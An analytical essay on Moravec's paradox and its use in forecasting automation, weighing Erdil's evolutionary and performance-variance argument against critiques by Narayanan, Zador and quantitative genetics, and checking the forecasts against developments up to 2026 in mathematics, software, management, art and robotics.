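# Moravec's paradox as a guide to which work AI automates first, and when

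## What Moravec's paradox claims

Moravec's paradox is the observation that formal reasoning has been easier to build into machines than human-level perception and movement. Computers played respectable chess long before any machine could reliably pick up the pieces. The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Other AI researchers of the 1980s, including Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks, made much the same point. People call it a paradox because they had expected machines to manage the things people find easy first, not because it contains a contradiction.

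People have long used the observation to forecast automation. If machines acquire skills in a regular order, someone who knows the order can guess which jobs will be automated first. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, attempted a detailed forecast of this kind, and much of the recent argument is about his version. But people have used the name "Moravec's paradox" for at least three different claims, and a forecast that follows from one need not follow from the others.

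### Moravec's observation

The best-known wording is in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make a computer perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He already held a form of this view in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), where he listed seeing, hearing, language and common-sense reasoning as the things computers did worst. At the time, he explained this mostly by the limits of hardware. Large parts of the nervous system work on those skills, and he calculated that a typical computer had about a millionth of the brain's power.

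*The Universal Robot*, a later essay, gives the clearest history behind the claim. According to Moravec (1991), computers in 1965 could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their machines so that the reasoning programs could collect information directly from the world. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether. Moravec judged their performance much worse than a six-month-old child's. He saw the same gap twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that ranked with the world's top hundred chess players, but somebody had to type in the moves.

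Moravec also estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level with a person at chess or theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. The estimates span a factor of a trillion. They are rough, and the one for perception is based on a comparison between the retina and the computer-vision programs of the day, but a gap this large could remain even if they were far off.

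Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. In *Mind Children* he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world, while abstract thought is "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People don't notice how good they are at seeing and moving because everybody else, and nearly every animal, is good at them too. He thought reasoning feels hard because the brain is poorly organised for it, even though it is easier in an absolute sense than seeing and moving.

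### Three claims under one name

Moravec made a fairly narrow historical claim that formal reasoning had turned out easier to build than sensorimotor skill, which joins perception to bodily movement, as in walking or handling objects. The popular version, the reversal claim, is that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and whatever is easy for people is hard for AI. This is much broader because it covers every task, including many that involve neither formal reasoning nor sensorimotor skill. A more cautious reading, the no-relation claim, is only that a task's difficulty for people is little or no guide to its difficulty for a machine.

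Four tasks are enough to distinguish these. Two are Erdil's examples, multiplication and the cats. The other two come from *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a critic of the paradox.

| Task | For people | For machines | Moravec's historical claim | The reversal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers in one's head | Hard | Easy since the 1950s | Fits | Fits |
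| Drawing a box around each cat in a photograph | Easy | Hard until the 2010s | Fits | Fits |
| Playing tic-tac-toe | Easy | Easy | Fits | Counterexample |
| Predicting hit songs | Hard | Hard | No bearing | Counterexample |

The no-relation claim has no column because no single task could support it or count against it; it is a statement about the whole collection. Score each task 0 for easy and 1 for hard, and the correlation between the human scores and the machine scores across these four rows is exactly zero. Cross out tic-tac-toe and the hit songs and it becomes −1, a perfect reversal. (Four hand-picked tasks prove nothing about tasks in general, of course, but they do show how much depends on who picks them.)

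The historical claim is also limited by the word "formal". Narayanan points out that Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, a planning system that worked out how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs succeed when someone can write down all the rules, as in chess, and fail when the problem is open-ended and requires common sense. Moravec would have agreed with at least part of this. In 1991 he complained that AI programs had no common sense, and that a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle. The early record therefore supports a claim about chess and theorem-proving, but extending it to law or laboratory science requires a further argument.

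### An early forecast about jobs

As early as 1994, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker used the reversal claim to predict which jobs AI would threaten. In *The Language Instinct*, Pinker (1994) wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He predicted that the new machines would endanger the jobs of stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were "secure in their jobs for decades to come".

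Pinker's evidence was a list of things any four-year-old can do: recognise a face, lift a pencil, walk across a room, answer a question. Unlike the others, the last is a language task, and he included it deliberately. He called sentence understanding one of the "hard easy problems", and suggested stumping a computer by asking it whether Chicago is bigger than a breadbox or whether zebras wear underwear. He was also unimpressed by the factory robots in car commercials, because they only welded and spray-painted, which didn't require them to see, hold or place anything.

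By the end of 2024, Erdil observes, chatbots spoke fluent English but there were still no comparable autonomous robots, so receptionists had lost a protection that cooks and gardeners kept. Erdil argues that language should be automated early because it is a recent skill in evolutionary terms. Pinker, starting from the same paradox, had grouped it with walking as hard to automate. Much of a receptionist's work is also routine, and the difficulty of a job's hardest tasks does not protect the rest. A booking website can take over a large share of the calls without understanding language.

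In his 1991 essay, Moravec expected the first general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010, and thought some of them would prepare gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and weed lawns. He and Pinker agreed about which skills were hard for machines but gave opposite advice about cooks and gardeners, and Pinker was closer on timing. They disagreed about how quickly machines would catch up on those skills, and knowing which skills have been harder so far does not settle that question.

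### Which tasks people count

Before *Mind Children* was published, Newell (1983), one of the founders of AI, had already called the idea a "myth" in a history of the field's disputes. He attributed it to the way researchers had divided up the work. From the late 1950s, those who thought in terms of continuous quantities and networks worked on recognising characters, speech and images, and mostly settled in electrical engineering departments. Those who thought in terms of symbols and programs worked on games, proofs and puzzles, and settled in computer science. The second group saw the first group's tasks as intellectually shallow compared with their own. According to Newell, this contrast led to the belief that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate and the abilities people share with animals very hard. The separation became official enough that in 1971 the organisers of the main AI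 conference decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

Newell's remarks are more a sociological diagnosis than a refutation, because one group can have the harder half of the work even if the two groups divided it for bad reasons.

Narayanan's objection is sharper because it identifies a specific sampling error. He says that testing the reversal claim would require taking a sample of tasks, rating how hard each is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. Nobody has done this, and the first difficulty is choosing the sample. Tasks can be sorted into a two-by-two grid by whether they are easy or hard for people and for AI. One cell contains tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring how bright an image is. Programmers solve thousands of these without mentioning them. The opposite cell contains tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or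 reading undeciphered scripts, where progress is so slight that few serious researchers work on them. Narayanan adds the "NP-complete" problems of computer science, which theorists have strong reasons to think no computer can solve efficiently in every case, so people work on approximate versions instead.

AI researchers and companies focus on the remaining two cells. Playing football is easy for people and hard for machines, and it makes a good target because human players show that it can be done. Searching the web is useful to automate because it is hard for people and easy for machines, so companies invest heavily in improving it. Anyone who looks only at these two cells will find a strong negative correlation, whatever the full grid contains. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers choose to work on, and cannot predict which ones will prove easy or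 hard.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that of a hundred tasks, 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people, and 10 are easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then +0.6, so human difficulty is a fairly good guide to machine difficulty. But if researchers discuss all 20 tasks that are easy for only one of the two, and just one task from each of the other groups, the correlation among those 22 tasks is about −0.8. This can happen even if everyone is honest and right about each individual task.

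Selective memory can create the same impression, even without the effect of research budgets. People judge how common something is partly by how readily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Most people would expect a computer to be able to add single digits and to struggle to find the shortest route through thousands of cities, so these cases make no impression. A grandmaster-level chess program that cannot move its own pieces is surprising and therefore easier to remember. After enough such examples, human and machine abilities come to look like opposites.

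A biased sample is a reason to discard the estimate of −0.8, but it doesn't show that there is little or no correlation, as some who make this argument conclude. The surprises come from comparing different kinds of task, and there is some reason to expect a positive correlation at least among tasks of the same kind. Ten-digit multiplication takes more work than two-digit multiplication for both people and computers, and a cat half hidden behind a sofa is harder for both to outline than a cat in plain view.

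### What Erdil set out to do

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published Ege Erdil's essay in its newsletter on 27 December 2024, when he was a researcher there. Less than four months later, he and two colleagues founded a company, Mechanize. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, said it would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to allow "the full automation of the economy", and estimated the wages at stake at about $18 trillion a year in the United States alone. Mechanize sells its training environments to AI laboratories and describes its current focus as software engineering, which is among the jobs that Erdil's essay expects AI to automate early. He therefore has a financial stake in part of his forecast, though he made it before founding the company.

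Erdil thought that Moravec's evolutionary explanation captured something important but was incomplete. In his essay, he wanted to develop it just enough to project which tasks AI would automate before others. He calls the result speculative and "grounded in less evidence than we might prefer".

He has a good answer to the sampling objection because he never makes the reversal claim. His first sentence says that difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI, and he keeps the name "Moravec's paradox" for the narrower observation about reasoning and perception. Tasks like tic-tac-toe and writing hit songs are consistent with a weak correlation, and they help keep it from being negative.

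Near the end, he says he also wants to counter the view that what is difficult for humans has no relation to what is difficult for AI. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on fundamentally similar principles, so one would naively expect the same things to be difficult for both. Natural selection hides this match because it is slow and has favoured some skills far more than others. On this view, human difficulty is informative once one corrects for optimisation pressure, meaning how long and how strongly natural selection has favoured being better at a skill.

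However, Erdil also writes that people naively rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than muscle control, "while the truth is the exact opposite". This is a reversal for those three skills, but all three are famous problems in AI and come from the part of the grid that Narayanan says gets all the attention, as do the multiplication and cat examples. The sampling objection therefore doesn't refute Erdil's thesis, but it removes much of the support the examples seem to give it. Nobody has rated a broad sample of tasks to see whether optimisation pressure explains the mismatches. Erdil instead offers a mechanism, based on what natural selection can and cannot build into a brain, and his forecast depends on whether that argument holds.

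## Erdil's argument from evolution to AI difficulty

Erdil's argument starts with an estimate of how much computing the brain does and ends with a way to guess how hard a task is for AI from how much people vary in their ability to do it. Some of the steps in between are stronger than others.

### The brain as a trained network

Erdil treats the brain as a neural network with about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. He assumes that a synapse does about as much work each time it fires as an artificial network does in one multiplication and addition. Synapses fire between 1 and 100 times a second on average, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. A single Nvidia H100 AI chip is in the same range. A person lives roughly a billion seconds by age 30, so the brain's "training" up to then comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

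If the strength of each synapse takes one byte to record, the brain holds 100 terabytes of information. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair carries 2 bits because there are four possible bases, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes, not the 400 megabytes Erdil gives. The correction doesn't change his conclusion that the genome holds far too little information to specify each connection in the brain, since 100 terabytes is still more than 130,000 times as much. This limit is called the genome information bottleneck.

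Erdil infers that the genome can specify only the brain's general architecture, its method of learning and some basic instincts, and that the brain learns the rest from experience during life. On his account, evolution is closer to designing a neural network and deciding how to train it than to the training itself, though people often compare it to the training.

### Where the brain is still ahead

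Epoch AI attributes performance differences between two systems to compute, data and algorithms. Erdil thought that the leading AI systems of 2024 already matched or exceeded the brain in compute, and used much more data. People still outperformed them at many tasks, so he concluded that the brain must have better algorithms. This inference was fairly new. Erdil said in an Epoch AI podcast comparing his forecasts with Barnett's that before 2022 or 2023, one could still have blamed the gap on a lack of computing power.

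Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no person can do. Erdil expects the brain's lead over AI to be largest at tasks that are old in evolutionary terms and made a large difference to reproduction. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even in a laboratory, bacteria with a trait as valuable as antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to predominate. The 100,000 years that Moravec allowed for abstract thought are only 4,000 human generations, at 25 years each. Seeing and moving are both old and valuable, while the reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new for natural selection to have optimised it much.

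Basic communication shows why Erdil added the condition about reproduction to Moravec's explanation. Judged by age alone, communication should be hard for machines, because animals have done it for a very long time. Yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that a good communicator gains little in a species where everyone else is bad at it, whereas an animal with better eyesight benefits whether or not its neighbours can see. This is plausible, but speed is a poor measure of communication, because two computers exchanging a file have already agreed on its format and neither has to work out what the other meant.

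### Skills present at birth

Five years before Erdil's essay, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) used the same bottleneck to support a rather different conclusion in *A critique of pure learning*. He calculated that recording which neuron each synapse connects to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits for the whole brain, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. He still argued that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. No learning algorithm has time to produce these behaviours from experience.

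Zador answers that the genome contains rules for wiring the brain, and that a short rule can specify many connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea on artificial networks. They trained a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits, and a "genome" network with about 2,000 parameters to generate those connections. The generated network got 94% of new digits right before any further training, compared with 10% for a random network and about 98% for a fully trained one. With roughly thousandfold compression, it still got 79%.

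The brain would need far greater compression than this, digit recognition is an easy task, and the digit network's innate skill gave it no head start in recognising clothes. Still, the experiment reveals a gap in Erdil's reasoning. A genome too small to list the brain's connections may be large enough to generate useful ones, so its small size doesn't show that people acquire nearly all their skill by learning.

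Zador agrees with Moravec that older skills are harder, and quotes his evolutionary explanation approvingly. He and Erdil disagree more about what AI lacks. If evolution mainly produced a better way of learning, researchers who discovered it could apply it to many tasks at once, but if evolution instead produced ready-made circuits for walking and grasping, AI systems would have to acquire the equivalent of each circuit from data.

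It also makes the training comparison less favourable to AI. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimisation around the inner loop of learning, and says that training an artificial network has to do the work of both. Erdil's estimate of 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP covers only the inner loop. An AI system may therefore use more compute and data than a person does in thirty years and still lack much of what a newborn starts with.

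### Other explanations for the gap

Erdil's argument also assumes that evolution had room to keep improving the old skills. If it found a near-optimal design for walking early on, the next few hundred million years added little, and a skill's age doesn't indicate how difficult it is. Erdil acknowledges this, but he takes AI's poor performance at some tasks as evidence, though not decisive evidence, that long optimisation does lead to much better designs. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the poor performance is what he set out to explain.

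Narayanan, who objects to how people choose the tasks, is harsher about the evolutionary explanation. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he calls it "highly dubious" and says AI researchers have a history of making things up about the brain. He speculates that reasoning may build on what animal brains have been doing for hundreds of millions of years, rather than being a separate skill, and that perhaps nobody can build it without that foundation. Zador held a milder version of this view. He thought language and reasoning might be fairly easy to achieve once the foundation was solid, and suggested that AI researchers aim for the intelligence of a mouse first.

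AI systems became capable of some skilled intellectual work before they matched the abilities of a mouse. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) observes that they can now pass medical licensing exams and write software but remain comparatively weak at sensing and acting in real time. Narayanan could reply that these systems learned from text written by people with bodies, and so indirectly acquired part of the foundation. That may be true, but it does little to weaken Erdil's forecast, which only requires that machines can reason well before they can move well.

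Narayanan also offers explanations unrelated to biology. Medical reasoning is limited by how much anyone knows about medicine. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately whether it won, but no comparable check exists for millions of legal arguments. This difference could explain why law is harder for AI than chess. Erdil's two conditions can't explain it, because chess and law are both recent and neither did much for our ancestors' reproduction.

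*NeuroAI and Beyond* gives a similar explanation for why physical tasks are hard for AI. Acting in the world requires continuous control with noisy, incomplete information, and mistakes have physical consequences that can't be reset. But today's AI learns mostly from fixed collections of text, images and video.

Computer vision is a useful test of these explanations because sight is a very old and valuable skill. According to Narayanan, object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 or 2013, when researchers began running learning methods largely known since the 1980s on graphics chips. Machines could recognise objects in photographs well before they could hold a fluent conversation, even though language evolved much later than sight. If optimisation pressure alone determined difficulty, language would have come first. The distinction between fixed data and real-time control fits better,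 since recognising objects in a photograph doesn't require real-time control.

Erdil can explain this too, because his full rule also predicts earlier automation when AI can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But then data explains much of what the evolutionary story was supposed to explain. The role of data also weakens his case that the remaining gap must be in algorithms. AI systems have read more than any person, but they may not have had more practice at gripping and lifting. In the podcast he concedes that cheap real-world data may be hard to get. A shortage of data could therefore explain much of the gap in sensorimotor skill that he attributes to the brain's algorithms.

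### From human differences to machine difficulty

The optimisation pressure a skill has faced can't be observed directly, so Erdil proposes estimating it from performance variance, which is how much people differ at a task after equal training. He reasons that strong selection should leave people much alike. Genes don't make one person's metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. His rule is that AI should automate a task earlier when there is a wider gap between the median person and the best after equal training. He admits that the rule "doesn't always work well" and calls it one signal among many.

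Erdil's main example is chess. A middling club player has an Elo rating of about 1200, and a world champion about 2800. Under the Elo formula, each 400-point lead multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten, so a 1600-point lead corresponds to odds of 10,000 to 1. Erdil estimates that chess programs needed about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000) of extra compute and better software to cover the same range. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use. Erdil argues that if some people still play as though they had 100,000 times the resources of others, evolution cannot have optimised people for chess.

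Barnett's contrasting example is assembling IKEA furniture. Most people can do it, even though it requires moving awkward parts around and placing screws precisely, which an ordinary factory robot can't do. Some people are faster, but Barnett suspects this is largely because others get tired of it. He sees this as a sign that evolution has made people very good at handling objects in general.

The two examples measure difficulty differently. Erdil measures the chess gap by the resources a machine needs to close it, while Barnett measures furniture assembly by whether people finish and how long they take. The 100,000-fold figure may reflect chess programs more than people, since it equals only 320 Elo points per tenfold increase in resources. A proper comparison would need the same calculation for a furniture-building robot, from ordinary to expert level, which neither Erdil nor Barnett gives.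 The chess example also fails Erdil's own condition of equal training, because world champions have usually practised far more than club players. He acknowledges that some of the difference may be environmental or cultural.

Readers raised related problems in comments on a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Stuart Buck argued that walking and talking seem easy only because nobody remembers the years spent learning them. Vasco Grilo replied that "easy" refers to the chance of success given some effort, and that nearly everyone succeeds at both after an ordinary upbringing. Buck then pointed to Olympic gymnasts and professional basketball players, whom hardly anyone could match however much they trained.

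Grilo answered that people have walked and run for a long time in evolutionary terms, but haven't done most of what gymnastics and basketball involve for long. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and a random 30-year-old could perhaps walk the distance in nine, about 4.5 times as long. He added that a random person given 4.5 times as long to think would still lose to the best chess players. Erdil's figures support him. At 320 Elo points per tenfold increase in resources, 4.5 times the resources would add about 210 points, a small part of the 1600. Grilo is also comparing an elite runner with someone who hasn't trained, so the marathon gap after equal training should be even smaller.

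Erdil's answer on gymnastics is less convincing. Balancing, jumping and swinging from things are not recent skills. More importantly, he uses variance in performance to identify which skills evolution has optimised. The measure adds little if we must already know a skill's evolutionary history to decide whether its variance counts.

### Does strong selection make people alike?

The best theoretical support for Erdil's argument comes from evolutionary psychology. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argued that complex adaptations must be nearly universal within a species because they depend on many genes, which sexual reproduction reshuffles. Suppose an adaptation needs 20 independently inherited genes and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in a million would have all 20, so the adaptation can't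 work reliably unless almost everyone has all the genes it needs.

This explains why nearly everyone has working eyes and hands, and perhaps why nearly everyone can assemble a bookcase. It doesn't show that everyone's eyes or hands should work equally well, as a comparison between the median and the best requires.

Geneticists have measured something closer to this in animals and plants. Their usual measure, heritability, is the share of a trait's total variation that comes from additive genetic differences, the kind that parents pass on most directly. It tends to be low for traits close to reproductive success, such as fertility and survival, which seems to support Erdil's argument. But in 1992 the biologist David Houle compared traits by dividing their additive genetic variance by the square of the trait's average instead of by the total variance. On this scale, traits close to reproductive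 success had about ten times as much genetic variance as bodily measurements. Their heritability is low because other sources of variation are even larger.

Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011), in *Heritability is not Evolvability*, found the same pattern in 1,465 estimates from 157 studies. The median estimate was about 1% for traits such as fertility and survival, and about 0.1% for lengths. The square roots of these medians give the typical genetic difference between individuals, which is about 10% of the average for traits such as fertility and survival, and 3% for lengths. The contrast depends on which traits are measured. Body weight was also at about 1%, partly because a small difference in every length produces a larger difference in volume.

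Selection removes genetic variation, but mutation keeps adding more. *How should we explain variation in the genetic variance of traits?* (Houle 1998) compared ten traits in fruit flies and found no support for the idea that stronger selection explains which traits vary less. The supply of new mutations mattered more. For example, many genes can damage a fly's fertility, while fewer affect its number of bristles. Ten traits in one species is a small sample, but it is enough to show that traits under strong selection can still vary widely.

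Human intelligence may be such a case. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes an argument by Penke and colleagues that selection has favoured intelligence but can't remove mutations as fast as they arise, because so many genes affect the trait. If they are right, large differences in mathematical ability don't show that evolution neglected reasoning. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, a review, says biologists still can't adequately explain why traits closely tied to reproductive success vary so much.

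This doesn't make a tenfold difference in metabolism likely. Genetic differences of 3% and 10% are both much smaller than the gaps Erdil has in mind for chess and mathematics. But the genetics gives little reason to treat a narrow range as evidence of strong selection, because body part lengths also vary little, and they vary less than fertility.

### The case of everyday speech

Speech is a fairer test of performance variance than chess, because nearly every child gets years of practice. Nearly every child also becomes fluent, so Erdil's variance rule implies that ordinary conversation should have been hard to automate. But language was automated early, which Erdil attributes to its recent evolution. In this case, evolutionary age was a better guide than variance.

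Perhaps selection for speech became intense once human culture took off, and made people similar in a short time. Erdil allows for this, since he says only that communication faced little optimisation pressure before then. But he gives no way to weigh a short period of strong selection against a long period of weaker selection, so his theory could have fit either result. The enormous supply of written text is a simpler explanation for why chatbots came early. The prediction also depends on which task is chosen. Almost everyone can chat but few can write a good novel, so going by performance variance, AI should have written good novels before it could hold a conversation. A forecaster who relied on performance variance alone would have grouped conversation with walking, as Pinker did in 1994.

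## The predicted order of automation and the record since 2024

Whatever the theory's weaknesses, Erdil used it to predict an order of automation specific enough to check against events. He expected AI to automate four kinds of work, partly or fully, before the rest.

### Early and late jobs

His list begins with the abstract parts of mathematics and science, including AI research. These skills are recent, natural selection hardly favoured them, and the best researchers achieve far more than typical ones. He saw one obstacle, a shortage of good training data, but thought companies could get around it by paying people to produce some and generating the rest artificially. Software engineering is also recent and has much more data, because there are far more programmers than researchers and sites such as GitHub hold large amounts of their code. The list also includes novels, music and digital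 images, where people don't care whether the artist is human.

The last item, senior management, is the most surprising. Erdil thinks people are particularly bad at running large organisations and that senior managers vary enormously in ability, so by his rule the job should be easy for AI. But he also expected a severe shortage of data and saw social and legal reasons to keep a person in charge, so he forecast that AI would make managers much more productive without replacing them.

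Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later because their work requires dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists also work in person, but Erdil doesn't group them with plumbers. His rule concerns the skills a job requires, and he thinks theirs don't include complex perception or movement. This is plausible for pharmacists, since software can check a prescription against a patient's other medicines without physically handling them. Teachers are a weaker example, because noticing which of thirty children is confused or about to misbehave requires complex perception, and reading faces is surely an old skill in evolutionary terms.

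Part of the list was easy to predict by December 2024. Chatbots were already writing code and robots weren't doing plumbing, so most people would have guessed, without any theory of evolution, that AI would automate software work first. The words "partly or fully" also make the forecast easy to satisfy. Management and driving are more informative because Erdil's rule and its rivals give different predictions for them.

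### Scores for 19,000 tasks

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extended the forecast to the whole US labour market. An exposure index scores how far a given technology could do the tasks in an occupation. Schaal took more than 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had three language models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) score each task 0, 1 or 2 on four factors:

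- Performance variance (PV) is how much equally trained workers in the same profession differ.
- Data abundance (DA) is how many digital examples of the task exist.
- Tacit knowledge (TK) is judgement and experience that people find hard to put into words. The scale runs backwards, so a 2 means the task needs little of it.
- The algorithmic gap (AG) is the brain's advantage over AI. This scale runs backwards too, and a 2 goes to tasks that a person can do almost entirely on a screen.

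An occupation's exposure E is a weighted average over its tasks:

E = Σ w × ¼(PV + DA + TK + AG) ÷ Σ w

The weight w is 2 for tasks that O*NET lists as core to the occupation and 1 for the others. For example, a job might have one core task with scores of 2, 2, 0 and 2, and one non-core task with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The tasks average 1.5 and 0.5, so the job's score is (2 × 1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or about 1.17 out of 2.

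Management, STEM and science jobs ranked as the most exposed groups, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least. The most exposed single occupations included online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers, and the least exposed included riggers, power-line repairers and quarry rock splitters. Pharmacy technicians also ranked in the top five, but Schaal suspects this is a mistake, because Gemini gave high scores to almost every occupation with "technician" in its title.

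Schaal's scores correlate at 0.72 with an index by Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who had GPT-4 and human raters judge whether a tool like GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes. The scores are negatively related to Frey and Osborne's (2017) index of jobs at risk from computers. In a regression that also includes several other indices, an occupation at the top of Frey and Osborne's scale scores 0.16 lower on Schaal's than one at the bottom. Schaal interprets this as a sign that language models threaten different jobs from earlier technology.

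The index does not independently confirm Erdil's list, though its top groups closely match it, because the models were working from his theory. Schaal told them that high variance suggests evolution hasn't optimised a task. He also gave them plumbing repairs as an example of a 0 on the algorithmic gap, and debugging software as an example of a 2 on data. Schaal concedes that such examples may have anchored the scores, though he doubts they explain the whole pattern, because no software job is in the top five. Even with neutral examples, the models would have been applying Erdil's criteria, so their answers could show at most that Erdil applied those criteria consistently. The match with Eloundou and colleagues is slightly better evidence, but it is still agreement between two sets of opinions about what AI could do.

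More usefully, Schaal's regressions compare each factor separately with the earlier indices. A one-point rise on the scale of Eloundou and colleagues goes with a rise of 1.06 in the algorithmic gap score and 0.74 in data abundance, but only 0.18 in performance variance, the factor Schaal chose to represent the evolutionary argument. Almost anything people do on a computer scores high on the other two factors, and the evolutionary argument isn't needed to expect language models to be good at such work.

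### Mathematics and software

Mathematics is the clearest success for Erdil's list. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, or about 6% of the problems posed, and that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space one needs to turn a needle around.

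In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that within a day dozens of people had compiled the proof and several independent checking programs had accepted it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a press report that Alpöge had guided Claude through months of work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

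Narayanan argues that AI reasons well only in closed domains such as chess, and that expert reasoning in open-ended ones, including law and scientific research, is "still very much unsolved". Research mathematics is much more open than chess, because a proof may need ideas nobody has had before. But a computer can check a proof, just as it can determine who won a chess game, and Narayanan considers such checks important. The results therefore fit his explanation about as well as they fit Erdil's, though they rule out a blanket claim that AI can't do research.

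Finding a proof is also only part of a mathematician's job. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and recruited outside experts to organise groups that would try to understand them. Alpöge published no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Erdil was right to limit his forecast to the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science.

Software engineering has also gone roughly as Narayanan expected. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and that the company was producing more code per person. Human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees began building tools to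 keep track of the agents. Anthropic sells these agents and has reorganised itself around them, so most employers are probably well behind. Still, the bottleneck is roughly where Narayanan's explanation would put it, because automatic tests can establish that a program runs, but somebody has to decide whether it is the program they wanted.

### Art and management

Mathematics is both easy to check and recent in evolutionary terms, so AI's success there can't show which property matters more. Novels and management are better tests. Both are recent and people vary greatly in their ability at both, but no computer can check whether a novel is good, and it may take years to learn whether a chief executive's decision was right. Erdil's rule implies that AI will automate both early, with a caveat about data for management. If automatic checking matters more, both should come late.

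Most of the available evidence consists of scores. Euronews (2026) gives the share of tasks that language models could theoretically help with as 91.3% in management and 83.7% in arts and media, against 61.7% in education and 59.9% for healthcare practitioners. This resembles Erdil's order, with teachers somewhere in the middle. But the figures, which come from Eloundou and colleagues' measure, are judgements about potential, and they count a task if AI could speed it up. Helping a novelist edit a chapter is very different from writing the novel. The healthcare group also combines pharmacists and surgeons, whom Erdil would separate.

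Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and implementation. Employees there spend time supervising agents, much as a manager supervises staff. If AI were as close to automating management as programming, we would expect judgement to lose value along with implementation, but it gained value. This suggests that wide differences between good and bad managers haven't made their work especially easy to automate. The evidence is thin because it comes from one unusual company, and agents may take over the supervision next. It is also compatible with Erdil's more cautious forecast that people would keep the management jobs.

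The prediction about art is harder to judge. Image and music generators were already popular when Erdil wrote, so partial automation of commercial illustration is only a weak test. Full automation of novel writing would be a much stronger one, but readers would have to agree that the novels were good.

### Robots

Robots can already perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, according to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026). These tasks make up 34% of all working hours. Robots can do most of them only in limited settings, so the finding need not contradict the idea that physical work is automated late. The Korean journalist 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, explains that the index distinguishes three kinds of setting: places designed around robots, such as assembly lines; fairly orderly places, such as warehouses; and unpredictable places,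 such as roads. A robot that can fit a part on an assembly line counts as able to do the task, even if it could not do it in a garage.

Nursing and general repair score low because today's robots can do little of the work even in highly controlled environments. General repair is close to what mechanics and plumbers do, so Erdil was right about the jobs on the list that are hardest to automate. Warehouse jobs score high, which is consistent with his theory because standard boxes and clear floors can remove much of the need for human-level perception.

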